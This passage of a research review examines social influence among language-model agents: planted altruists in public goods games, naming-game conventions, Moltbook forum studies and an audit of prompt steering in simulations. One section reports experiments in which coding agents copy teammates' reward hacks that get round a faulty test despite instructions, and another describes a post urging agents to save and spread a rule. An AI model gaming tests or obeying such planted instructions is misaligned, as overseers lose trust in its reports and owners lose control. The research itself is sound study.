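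A planted altruist also increases cooperation among people. In *Suckers or Saviors?*, Weber and Murnighan (2008) put a confederate who always contributed into groups of four students. The other members contributed in 9.5 of the last 16 rounds on average, compared with 7.0 in groups without a confederate. Each token given in that game returned 0.67 tokens to the giver. When Weber and Murnighan reanalysed an older experiment with a return of 0.30, the same as in the agents' game, members of groups with a consistent contributor gave more often but did not give larger amounts. But at that return, four people who all give everything gain only 20%, whereas ten players who do so triple their wealth, so the agents had more reason to follow.

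### Splitting a contribution into three parts

To find out why the agents gave more, Hu and colleagues divided each contribution into what the other players actually gave on average, the agent's error in predicting this, and its "strategic deviation", the gap between what it gave and what it had predicted:

own share = others' actual share + (prediction − others' actual share) + (own share − prediction)

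If the others give 60% and an agent predicts 50% and gives 45%, the equation is 45 = 60 − 10 − 5. The agent underestimates the others' contributions by 10 points and gives 5 points less than it expects of them.

Two anchoring agents lowered the belief error by 5.0 points and the strategic deviation by 4.1. Hu and colleagues interpret the first result as scepticism about the altruists and the second as a moral hazard. They argue that agents with a guaranteed safety net become less willing to cooperate, so better surroundings hide "a deterioration in moral preference".

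Much of this follows from arithmetic. Imagine agents that always give 50%, whoever is in the group. Without anchoring agents, the others also give 50% on average. With two, each agent plays with seven others that give 50% and two that give 100%, an average of 61.1%. The agent now gives 11.1 points less than the others although its own conduct hasn't changed. Its belief error and strategic deviation have to add up to −11.1. In general, when there are two anchoring agents, the two parts must on average add up to

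−(2/9) × (100% − average share given by the language-model agents)

The reported falls add up to 9.1 points, which is what this formula gives if the agents contributed 59% on average. The decomposition can show how the gap divides between beliefs and choices, but the gap itself isn't evidence that the agents became less moral, because they could have closed it only by contributing everything.

The anchoring agents also seem to have raised expectations. An agent's prediction equals its contribution minus its strategic deviation, so if the deviation fell by 4.1 points and contributions did not fall, predictions must have risen by at least 4.1 points. They still rose less than the others' actual giving. Human leaders work in much the same way, by changing what followers expect of each other.

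People also normally give less than they expect others to give. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) argue that cooperation usually declines because many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less. A small negative deviation therefore doesn't distinguish the agents from human players who hold a cooperative norm imperfectly.

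Hu and colleagues also counted words in the agents' reasoning, using Chinese keyword lists. With two anchoring agents, words about risk became rarer while words about cooperation and trust stayed about as common. They interpret this as agents relaxing rather than adopting a norm. But risk words fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 per 100 characters, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They dismiss a statistically significant change in trust words as a product of the large sample, yet the evidence for a change in risk words is no stronger (F = 8.54, against 8.65 for trust). The cooperation list also includes the word for "contribution", which an agent is likely to use even when explaining why it will contribute nothing.

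### The game with strangers

The transfer test came in round 11. Each agent learned that it would play a single round with nine new strangers. It had 10 tokens, no record of anyone's past contributions and no anchoring agents in its group. The program kept only the agent's last belief summary from the earlier rounds.

The number of anchoring agents an agent had played with made no significant difference overall, but the backbone model made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4.1 tokens, Gemini gave much more, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. The abstract's statement that most agents "reverted to self-interest" therefore fits GPT-4.1 much better than the other two. Gemini may also have given so much by default that an earlier example could raise its giving only a little.

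GPT-4.1 was also the exception. After public games with two anchoring agents, it gave the strangers an estimated 2.14 tokens more than its other results would predict. The same combination had raised its strategic deviation during the main game. Hu and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a trained tendency to go along with what others seem to want, and describe the generosity in round 11 as a continued strategic mask. Later they write that GPT-4.1's "immediate reversion to self-interest" without scrutiny confirms that its generosity was feigned. These accounts can't both be right about the same condition. If they treat continued generosity as a mask and a return to self-interest as evidence of mere compliance, no result of the test could have counted as internalisation.

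The exception may also be a coincidence. It is based on six sessions with 48 language-model agents. A full analysis of the four factors estimates 35 effects, so one or two would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if none were real.

### What the transfer test can detect

The belief summary that an agent took into round 11 drew on its reasoning in a few recent rounds. The test can detect internalisation only if the agent happened to write the norm into that summary. A belief that everyone ought to give their fair share might have changed the agent's choice, but it could sensibly ignore a note that the group was giving about 60%, because those players were gone. The published results don't include the summaries.

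The test would be more informative if some agents entered round 11 with their full history, others with the summary, and others with no memory. If agents with the full history still ignored the example, that would be much better evidence of compliance. Agents with no memory would show what each model does by default. The Valley Tribe's ablation without reflection on Yuri also left open how much an agent's written lessons matter.

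The transfer test also changed the incentives. During the main game, giving could pay for itself by increasing everyone's wealth, but this wasn't possible in a single round. An agent that had treated its contributions as an investment would stop in round 11, which would suggest that its cooperation was strategic. But an agent that had accepted a norm of giving in long-term groups might also stop, because it had learned nothing about single encounters. Making round 11 the first of ten rounds with the strangers would have kept the incentives the same.

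The study has fewer independent observations than it appears to. Hu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 0. Agents with the same model and instructions should then make nearly the same first choice. In an anonymous game they would also get nearly the same feedback, so they could keep making similar choices for all ten rounds. Repeated sessions would differ mainly because of small irregularities in how the companies run their models. The analysis accounts for similarity between agents in the same session, but three near-copies of a session can still make a result look more certain than it is, because they don't show how much it would change with a slightly different prompt. Bin Tareaf ran each repeated game 30 times for nearly every model, at a temperature of 0.7.

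### Examples in the context window

Hu and colleagues attribute their results to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. On this view, the anchoring agents' contributions are examples that indicate the group is cooperative. The model continues the pattern, and the effect ends when the examples leave the prompt.

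This is a plausible account of how the agents came to cooperate, but it doesn't settle whether they internalised anything. Everything a prompted agent learns is in its context. An agent that wrote "I give my share whoever I play with" in its notes, and then did so among strangers, would meet the usual definition of internalisation even though it learned in context. Whether a norm is stored in text or in weights doesn't determine whether it guides conduct once the role model has gone.

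The anonymous games are a better reason to doubt that the agents were following a role model, because players saw only an average and could not tell that anyone had given everything. The trends reported above appear to come from those games, since Hu and colleagues estimate the effect of public contributions separately. A higher average may therefore have been enough to produce the trends, just as Yang found that a number alone could move an agent's opinion about as far as a neighbour's view did. Researchers could test this by replacing the altruist with several players who each give a little more, keeping the average the same.

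Examples may also work better when they come with arguments. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-14B on cooperative reasoning and persuasive dialogue, then put it in a team with four untrained copies. The team discussed each move and then voted on whether to cooperate with a rival team. The one trained member raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%. When it could only announce its vote, cooperation was 38%.

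Hsing and colleagues conclude that persuasion drives the effect. However, teams of five with four muted trained members cooperated only half the time. Four votes are a majority, so the trained members must often have voted against cooperating. Muting them seems to have changed their own choices as well as their influence. Hsing and colleagues also replaced the trained members with untrained ones once cooperation was stable, and judged the result to be partial internalisation.

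A disposition trained into the weights carried over more clearly. Hsing and colleagues put 100 trained agents into a survival game that was not part of their training and instructed them to exploit others. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents given the same instructions. This shows that the effects of training can survive a new setting and a selfish prompt. Because all 100 agents were trained, it leaves open whether the influence of a role model's example would survive too.

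### Whether people would pass

People sometimes carry cooperation into a new setting. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had 96 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas under rules that made cooperation either worthwhile or pointless. Each participant then divided some money with a stranger who had no say. Those used to cooperating gave away 22.7%, and the others gave 9.5%. There were only six sessions, but an online experiment with 237 people had a similar result (27.4% against 16.5%), even though the recipients had taken no part in the earlier games. The effect was weaker among people who did well on a short test of reflective thinking.

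Those participants had got used to rules that rewarded cooperation, which is different from watching one altruist, and the comparison group had got used to defection. Another experiment, *Can Formal Institutions Lead to the Spillover Effect of Cooperation?* (Mekvabishvili, 2021), found that strong formal institutions greatly improved cooperation in a public goods game while in force, but did not seem to make people more prosocial afterwards. Planted altruists may also have limited reach. *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2010) placed players who always gave everything in networks of 24 and found that the positive effect spread only to their direct neighbours.

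People might therefore fail the agents' test too, even with the advantage of remembering the whole game. In a closer human equivalent of round 11, a newcomer would read a former player's notes about what the others were likely to give, then play once with nine strangers.

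## How conventions and cheating spread from a few agents

An agent doesn't need high standing or a generous character to change what other agents do. In the experiments below, ordinary agents changed the behaviour of larger groups, in one case by insisting on a different name and in the other by cheating on a test. Nobody had introduced them as leaders, so the results show how much influence an agent can have without the reputation Elder Yuri starts with.

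### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents could agree on a name without anyone coordinating them. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025. A standard group has 24 agents, all run by the same model. The program picks two agents at random and shows them the same ten letters, each in a different order. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. The program then picks another pair.

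Each agent's prompt includes its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points. It describes a game against a single "Player 2" and never mentions a group, so nothing in it rewards agreement across the population. Groups still settled on one letter with all four models tested. This took about 15 rounds with three of the models and longer with Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

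In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents run by Llama 3.1 repeated their first letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. When one letter gets slightly ahead, agents who choose it match more often, so more of them keep it.

All 40 groups settled on M, though Q and M should each have won about half the time if the letters were interchangeable. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. The bias appeared by the third interaction, when agents chose M 56.3% of the time. An agent that plays M against Q, then switches and plays Q against M, chooses M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it should choose Q just as often, but it does so only 45.1% of the time. This asymmetry grows because it affects what later partners remember.

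All 40 groups run by Llama 3 also settled on M, although single agents had chosen Q slightly more often. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 26 of 40 groups settled on M. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence of a collective bias for that model and pair of letters.

Testing a backbone model on its own may not show which convention a group of its agents will adopt. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's individual preference, or create a preference where the model had none. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words after every possible interaction history, then used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. The winning word became more predictable as group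 size increased. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A small tribe could therefore adopt by chance a norm that a larger tribe run by the same model would never adopt.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with groups in which every agent remembered only matches on one letter, and had some agents insist on the other. The table shows how many of these insistent agents were needed to convert the rest. Groups tend to settle on the letter M by themselves.

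| Backbone model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The figure for Llama 3.1 is zero because its groups abandoned Q without any opposition. Only the Claude figures are close to the quarter that overturned a convention among people. The Llama 3 figures come from three runs and agents with a shorter memory, while the others come from ten runs each.

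The payoffs don't explain why such small minorities succeed. If an agent meets the new letter with probability p, its expected score is

keeping the old letter: 100 × (1 − p) − 50 × p

switching to the new one: 100 × p − 50 × (1 − p)

Switching scores better than keeping the old letter only when p is above one half. With five committed agents in a group of 24, an ordinary agent at first meets one of them in 5 of every 23 interactions. It would average about 67 points by keeping the old letter and lose about 17 by switching. But the prompt describes only one partner, so to the agent, Player 2 appears to have just changed letters, and following makes sense. Agents that knew they were in a group might be harder to convert.

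### Whether the agents were repeating published research

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models' training data probably includes research on coordination games, so the agents could be reproducing published findings instead of organising themselves. To check, they described the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but they were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge.

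Barrie and Törnberg also pointed to a rule in the simulation code that cuts an agent's list of names down to the last one that matched, which makes later matches more likely whatever the model does. This objection is weaker, because the rule treats all names alike and so can't explain why groups favour some of them.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. The models always answered one player. A model that assumes a single opponent should stick to the first name that works. But if all the agents had done so, different pairs would have stuck to different names and the group would never have agreed. Memorising how the game ends also doesn't explain how a minority could overturn an agreement, or why Llama 3.1 groups dropped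 the name Q unprompted.

The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were following a script for the whole group, because no agent could see the group and no published theory predicts that M will beat Q. But the reply doesn't show where each agent's own rule came from. When asked, the models recommend repeating a choice that worked, and they may well have learned this rule from the literature.

The two sides also use the word "emergent" differently. For Flint Ashery and colleagues, it means that a group-wide pattern arises from local choices, even if every one of those choices could have come from a textbook. Barrie and Törnberg want evidence that the agents organise themselves as people do, and they suggest that getting it would require a game the models have never encountered. Neither side has shown whether a model that recognises a game uses that knowledge when it plays.

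Agents don't seem to need explicit rewards to reach agreement. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o agents settled on a name in a version of the game without rewards. In the original game, however, the experimenters supplied points. Anagnou and Salge argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) that the game therefore shows that agents can sustain a norm when they have something to gain or lose, but not what norms they would form without such incentives.

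Contamination may be a bigger problem for moral games. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention informal tests with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Most models' responses attributed their choices to existing research. Sharing food or contributing to a common pot is closer to the ultimatum game than to choosing a letter, because the literature describes both what selfish players should do and what people actually do.

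### Cheating after seeing a teammate cheat

Agents can adopt a new letter without breaking a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents would also copy something their instructions forbade. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions told the agent not to get round the tests and to report a task it couldn't complete. In team conditions, it could also open a record of its teammates' submissions, which were usually labelled accepted or rejected.

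Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the designs and main comparisons in advance. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the rest ran on five other commercial models.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of the contrast with lone agents comes from the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received that sentence and had nothing to copy, 30 of 68 cheated. The effect of the example itself is clearer in an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

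| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every Claude model or setting. Vaid notes that in *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

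A teammate's cheat may spread because it shows an agent a method that works, or because it suggests that the method is allowed. Vaid found evidence for both explanations. When the record came with a note saying that the test was faulty, cheating by gpt-4.1 fell from 86% to 44%, although the method was still in view. But a working cheat with no name attached raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no further difference. The cheater's own recommendation in the team chat had no effect either. The prestige account predicts that agents will follow particular individuals, and these results show little sign of that. The experiments did not vary group membership, which changed how people responded to a cheat.

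Rejecting the cheat only partly protected the team. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance and penalising the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. Social learning from rewards would predict a larger fall, so the method itself probably accounts for much of the copying.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. This figure is harder to interpret because 33% of team agents in an earlier experiment cheated before they had anything to copy, and the article describes no group that worked under the reviewer without seeing a cheat.

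The cheating carried over to new problems if the agent kept its history. In one test, a second problem followed in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. Most agents in the 70% group had probably cheated on the first problem themselves, so they could have been repeating their own conduct as much as their teammate's. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The altruists' example in the public goods game also failed to carry over when the program kept only a summary.

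### Cheating in networks

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw an unlabelled record of six neighbours' latest code. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When those 64 stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

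The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence than the experiments that planted a record, because after the first round the agents' own choices determined who had a cheating neighbour. Some agents also cheated without copying anyone. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did with an empty record. The spread also depended on the task, as there was no cheating among the 3,055 agents counted in a second problem.

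Honest agents could slow the spread, but a good example wasn't enough. When the record included a note from an honest agent reporting the fault, 78 of 84 agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 81 without the note. A warning in the team chat worked much better when the cheat had no label, reducing the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the record showed one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The results in the Valley Tribe could also depend on where the program puts information about Yuri and what else appears beside it.

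### Influence on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote in topical communities, opened in January 2026 and lets researchers look for influence among agents outside an experiment. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents' posts became more similar to another agent's post after they commented on it. On average they did not, and the results were much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day. Agents also did not move towards the style or subject of their own most popular posts.

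They also looked for lasting leaders by ranking agents each day by how much attention they received from prominent agents. Only a few agents stood out on any day, and these changed from day to day. An elder like Yuri, whose standing largely lasts a month, would be unusual on Moltbook.

Some studies describe prominence as influence without measuring changes in behaviour. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), an agent's reputation score correlated moderately with its number of followers (0.43), which doesn't show that the followers changed their behaviour. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that in one community, other agents commented after each of three prominent agents in 97% of cases. A busy thread would attract more comments anyway, so showing influence would require a comparison with similar threads where those three agents didn't comment.

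On AI-Gram, a network where agents post pictures, themes introduced by less connected agents spread somewhat more widely. *AI-Gram* (2026) warns that apparent adoption may be coincidence, since the agents post often and see partly random feeds.

The results from Moltbook don't necessarily contradict the laboratory experiments. Vaid's agents saw a solution to the problem they were working on and acted immediately, and agents in the naming game earned points for matching. On Moltbook, Li, Li and Zhou looked for lasting changes in agents' wording and subjects, which the agents had no particular reason to change. Their method could miss an agent that copied a single action and then returned to its usual topics, as well as any influence on agents that read a post but didn't comment.

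Memory may also matter. An agent that remembers little between sessions can hardly show lasting influence, just as most of the extra cheating disappeared when only notes remained. Accounts differ on how much Moltbook's agents remember.

### What observation cannot separate

A group of agents can become more alike without its members influencing each other. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 42 Moltbook communities over 100 days. In some, posts became more similar over time, but agents that stayed for at least 10 of the 18 weeks did not grow more alike. Newcomers already resembled the community they joined, and agents that fitted in tended to stay longer. The hunter-gatherer band's moral makeup also changed without any agent changing type. Someone who saw only the group averages could have mistaken either change for a group learning a norm.

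Shared training is another possible cause, since two agents run by the same model may produce the same phrase without either having read the other. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) proposes tracing the spread of ideas through phrases of two to five words that appear in several agents' posts, and assumes that the longer phrases rarely arise independently. That assumption is risky when the agents may share a model.

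People direct many of the agents as well. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting habits. Researchers usually can't see these files, so two agents may agree because their owners gave them similar instructions. Owners can also tell an agent to post something. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect this from timing, since agents left to themselves wake up and check the forum at regular intervals. The measure is

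irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence. None of six viral phenomena, such as the agents' supposed religion, clearly began with an autonomous agent. Irregular posting can have causes other than human influence, though, and an agent that posts at regular intervals may still be expressing its owner's opinions.

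It can be hard to tell how well even a direct request to copy something works. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a post that asked agents to write in a certain community, pass the invitation on and save the rule in their memory. Seven accounts, which posted at equal rates and were apparently automated, wrote the great majority of the posts that appeared there. A few other agents seem to have followed the instructions on their own, so counting all the posts would greatly exaggerate how persuasive the request was.

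An experiment on the platform could separate these causes better than more observation. The operators could hide a random selection of a prominent agent's posts from half of the agents that would normally see them. Both halves would then have similar models, owners and interests, so a later difference in their behaviour would be evidence of influence. The operators could also show some of the same posts under an unknown agent's name to test whether the author's standing mattered.

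## Audits of whether simulated social behaviour comes from the prompt

If a prompt tells an agent to follow the majority and it does, the result shows only that the model follows instructions. Hints about the expected result (demand characteristics) can have the same effect as instructions, so psychologists often hide an experiment's purpose. In Martin Orne's 1959 study of hypnosis, for example, the expected effect appeared only in participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Language models may also recognise a classic experiment from their training data.

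*The PIMMUR Principles* reports an audit of how common these problems are in simulations with language-model agents. The auditors searched four databases for papers published between December 2022 and May 2026 and found 576 eligible studies in 350 papers. They judged each study on six criteria, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

### The six criteria

| Criterion | What a study needs to do | Example of a failure |
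|---|---|---|
| Profile | Give agents characteristics such as a background, values, a personality or a role | Every agent is just "a helpful assistant" |
| Interaction | Let one agent's behaviour affect what another agent receives | The prompt states that ten peers chose option A, but no peers exist |
| Memory | Have agents act repeatedly and keep some record of earlier rounds | Each agent rewords a message once and passes it on |
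| Minimal control | Avoid unnecessary instructions that push agents towards the expected result | The prompt tells agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias" |
| Unawareness | Keep models from working out what the experiment tests | The prompt closely follows a famous experiment |
| Realism | Compare the results with data on people | The researchers compare them only with a mathematical model |

Minimal control is the hardest of these to judge. An instruction breaks the rule if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. For example, researchers simulating rumours have to tell agents to talk to their neighbours, but don't have to tell them to be sceptical.

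The auditors used six recent language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to judge minimal control and unawareness. To test unawareness, they gave each model a study's instructions, told it to forget them, and asked it to name the social phenomenon under study. A study failed on unawareness if at least three models identified the experiment, and on minimal control if at least three found content that could steer agents towards the result.

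### What the audit found

Of the 576 studies, 91.1% failed at least one criterion, and only 14 (2.4%) met all six. The remaining 6.5% failed none but left out information the auditors needed. The percentages below exclude missing answers, so the true rates are probably lower.

| Criterion | All studies (576) | Public goods and shared resources (28) | Emergence of norms, institutions and culture (27) |
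|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 85.4% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Interaction | 92.6% | 96.4% | 88.9% |
| Memory | 83.5% | 95.5% | 81.0% |
| Minimal control | 46.7% | 57.9% | 60.0% |
| Unawareness | 37.7% | 10.5% | 40.0% |
| Realism | 36.1% | 29.6% | 24.0% |

The 10.5% seems to represent 2 of the 19 studies whose prompts the auditors could test. Models recognised almost all the public goods games, so the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment with planted altruists may well have recognised what kind of game they were playing. Studies of emerging norms were harder to recognise, perhaps because their settings vary more.

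The average recognition rate across the six models was 65.2%, compared with 50.8% in an earlier pilot with older models such as GPT-4o. The auditors conclude that more capable models are less suitable for these experiments. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, and the auditors selected them differently, so part of the increase could come from the choice of studies. Giving the old and new models the same prompts would show whether the newer models have a higher recognition rate.

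A model that can name an experiment when asked may not recognise it while playing. The dispute over the naming game also left this question open. Recognition when asked is therefore a warning sign, and only rerunning the experiment can show whether recognition changed the result.

### Five experiments rerun

The auditors reran five published experiments, first with the original prompts and then with designs that met the criteria. They chose papers that had released their code, failed the minimal control or unawareness criterion, and claimed that their agents behaved much like people.

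In a simulation by Liu, Chen and colleagues, 30 agents discussed a false news story for 20 rounds and decided whether to believe it. Their prompt included the line "As humans often exhibit confirmation bias, you should demonstrate a similar tendency". With that line, 56.1% of the agents believed the story at the end, compared with 32.8% without it. When auditors reworded the rest of the prompt, the line still made a difference of 16 points. The instruction therefore explains much of the belief, but not all of it. The agents' behaviour without the line was not necessarily human-like either, because they often relied on the model's own knowledge, for example by using basic geography to reject a story about hurricanes at the equator.

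Cisneros-Velarde tested balance theory, which holds that people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies. The original prompt told each of three agents how the others felt about each other, then asked whether its opinion of one of them would be positive or negative. The relations ended up balanced in 60.7% of cases. In the new version, the agents had personalities, described each other in their own words, and had to work out the other relationships from conversation. The share fell to 34.4%.

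When the auditors introduced these changes separately, hiding the relationships seemed to matter most. They attribute this to recognition, and agents in the original version did cite balance theory by name in their reasoning. But hiding the relationships also removes information that agents need. An agent that doesn't know its two friends are enemies has no reason to drop either, whether or not it has heard of the theory. The auditors report that agents typically noticed such conflicts and kept both friends anyway, which supports their explanation, but don't say how often this happened. A better test would keep the relationships visible in a setting that models don't recognise.

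Two other results weakened. Liu, Zhang and colleagues told chains of 15 agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible", and messages lost their meaning faster once the auditors removed those words. Cho and colleagues showed an agent a list of its peers' answers to a question. The agent changed its own answer less often when it instead had to learn their views by talking to them, although a majority is also harder to detect in a conversation than in a list.

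The last experiment held up. De Marzo and colleagues studied how a few members of a network come to have very many friends. Each newcomer saw how many friends the others had and chose whom to befriend. In the auditors' version, newcomers chatted with everyone and chose on the basis of their impressions. In both versions, the share of agents with k friends was consistent with a power law, in which it falls in proportion to

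k^(−α)

The estimates of α were 1.90 and 2.13, which differ by much less than the margin of error, though that margin was wide. The original design had failed three criteria, so failing a criterion is a reason to check a finding rather than proof that it is wrong.

The auditors say such results "often vanish or reverse" once a study meets the criteria, but that is too strong for these five. Belief in the false stories and the share of balanced relations each fell by just over 40%. The reruns also used older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so they don't show how newer models behave when they recognise an experiment.

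### How reliable the judgements are

The auditors checked their model judges against people using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Models were good at deciding which papers belonged in the audit. In a sample of 100, they agreed with human reviewers on 97.0%, against 67.3% expected by chance, which gives

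κ = (0.970 − 0.673) / (1 − 0.673) ≈ 0.91

The six models were much less reliable at detecting steering. Their kappa averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.24 for Gemini 3.7 to 0.61 for Qwen3.8 and Kimi-K3. If chance agreement is one half, a kappa of 0.49 means a model and a person agree on about three prompts in four. This check covered only 33 simulations, and the human judges were two of the auditors.

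The headline figure that 50.6% of prompts contained steering is an average over judges that disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 flagged 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 flagged 27%. A combined verdict may be more reliable than a single model's, but the rule was strict because a three-to-three tie counted as a failure.

Model judges also tended to flag assigned personality traits, which the human judges accepted as a normal way to make agents differ. A model judge might therefore flag the selfish drive in the Valley Tribe, but that drive is legitimate because Liao and colleagues set out to study followers with different drives.

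The auditors apply the criteria to studies that look for human-like behaviour or use agents as stand-ins for people. A study of AI agents themselves doesn't need human data, but hints in its prompts can still make its results misleading.

### Changes in format and wording

The format of a prompt can affect the result even when the prompt contains no hints. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and wrote the same strategic persona in several formats. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one. The largest difference between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

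The description of the game mattered less. Switching between neutral, moral and risk-related wording changed cooperation by up to 19.3 points with GPT-5.2 and by less than 10 points with the other three models.

Testing a single GPT-5.2 agent against scripted opponents would have greatly underestimated the effect of the persona's format. In that test, switching from the plain to the descriptive format changed its cooperation by 27 points on average. The difference can grow when two agents play each other, because both have the new format and each can react to the other's defections. With DeepSeek the difference shrank, so interaction doesn't always magnify it.

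Ye and colleagues recommend separating changes that are relevant to a claim from changes that should make no difference. Yuri's wealth is relevant because if only a rich elder influences the tribe, the claim should be limited to rich role models. The layout of a persona should make no difference, and if it does, the result depends on how the researchers built the simulation. The same team had argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. By that standard, claims about Yuri are weakly supported, since Liao and colleagues tested rewordings only in the game where he is absent.

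### Applying the criteria to the Valley Tribe

The Valley Tribe easily meets three of the criteria. Its members have different moral types, affect each other through gifts and robberies, and keep a record of recent days. It would probably also meet the realism criterion, because Liao and colleagues surveyed people about similar dilemmas and the audit requires only that a study make such a comparison.

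Unawareness is more doubtful, because a model could easily guess that the study is about cooperation. The planning prompt describes the valley as a "resource-scarce tribal simulation", and the reflection prompt asks for notes on the dilemma between cooperation and selfishness. Names like universal_1 and reproductive_2 also give followers hints about each other's moral type, and the action that harms the valley is called exploitResource. Researchers could check whether the model guesses the study's purpose by using the audit's question on GPT-4o, the model behind the agents.

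If GPT-4o does recognise the study, the problem will be hard to fix. The auditors suggest using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, because their training data can't include later experiments. But stories about wise and generous elders are much older than social psychology, so even such a model might have learned the expected outcome from them.

Minimal control raises the most specific concerns, starting with the prompt for choosing an action. It reminds every agent that exploiting and robbing are "morally questionable". The simulation would run without this reminder, so it breaks the audit's rule if the followers' improvement would largely disappear without it. Even if tribes without Yuri receive it too, the reminder could strengthen his influence by telling followers how to interpret his example. To find out, researchers could run tribes with and without Yuri, each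 with and without the reminder, and compare

Yuri's effect with the reminder = score with Yuri − score without Yuri

with the same difference in tribes that never receive it. If Yuri raises the selfish followers' score by 1.0 with the reminder and by 0.9 without it, the wording hardly matters. If he raises it by only 0.2 without the reminder, most of his apparent influence depends on that sentence. The daily bulletin needs a similar test, because it reports exploitation under the heading "WARNING" and describes it as harmful. A neutral version would just report who took what.

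Yuri's wealth is another concern, since he starts with 16.5 times as many health points as a follower. One published plan mentions that "Many agents have very low HP", so agents can apparently see each other's health and may attribute Yuri's good health to his way of life. He also hardly needs the food he gives away. A control run could start him with 24 points like everyone else, and another could add a rich elder who only gathers food. Wealth may be necessary to change selfish followers, but it probably isn't enough, since they stayed selfish when Yuri's cooperation failed, even though his starting health was apparently no lower.

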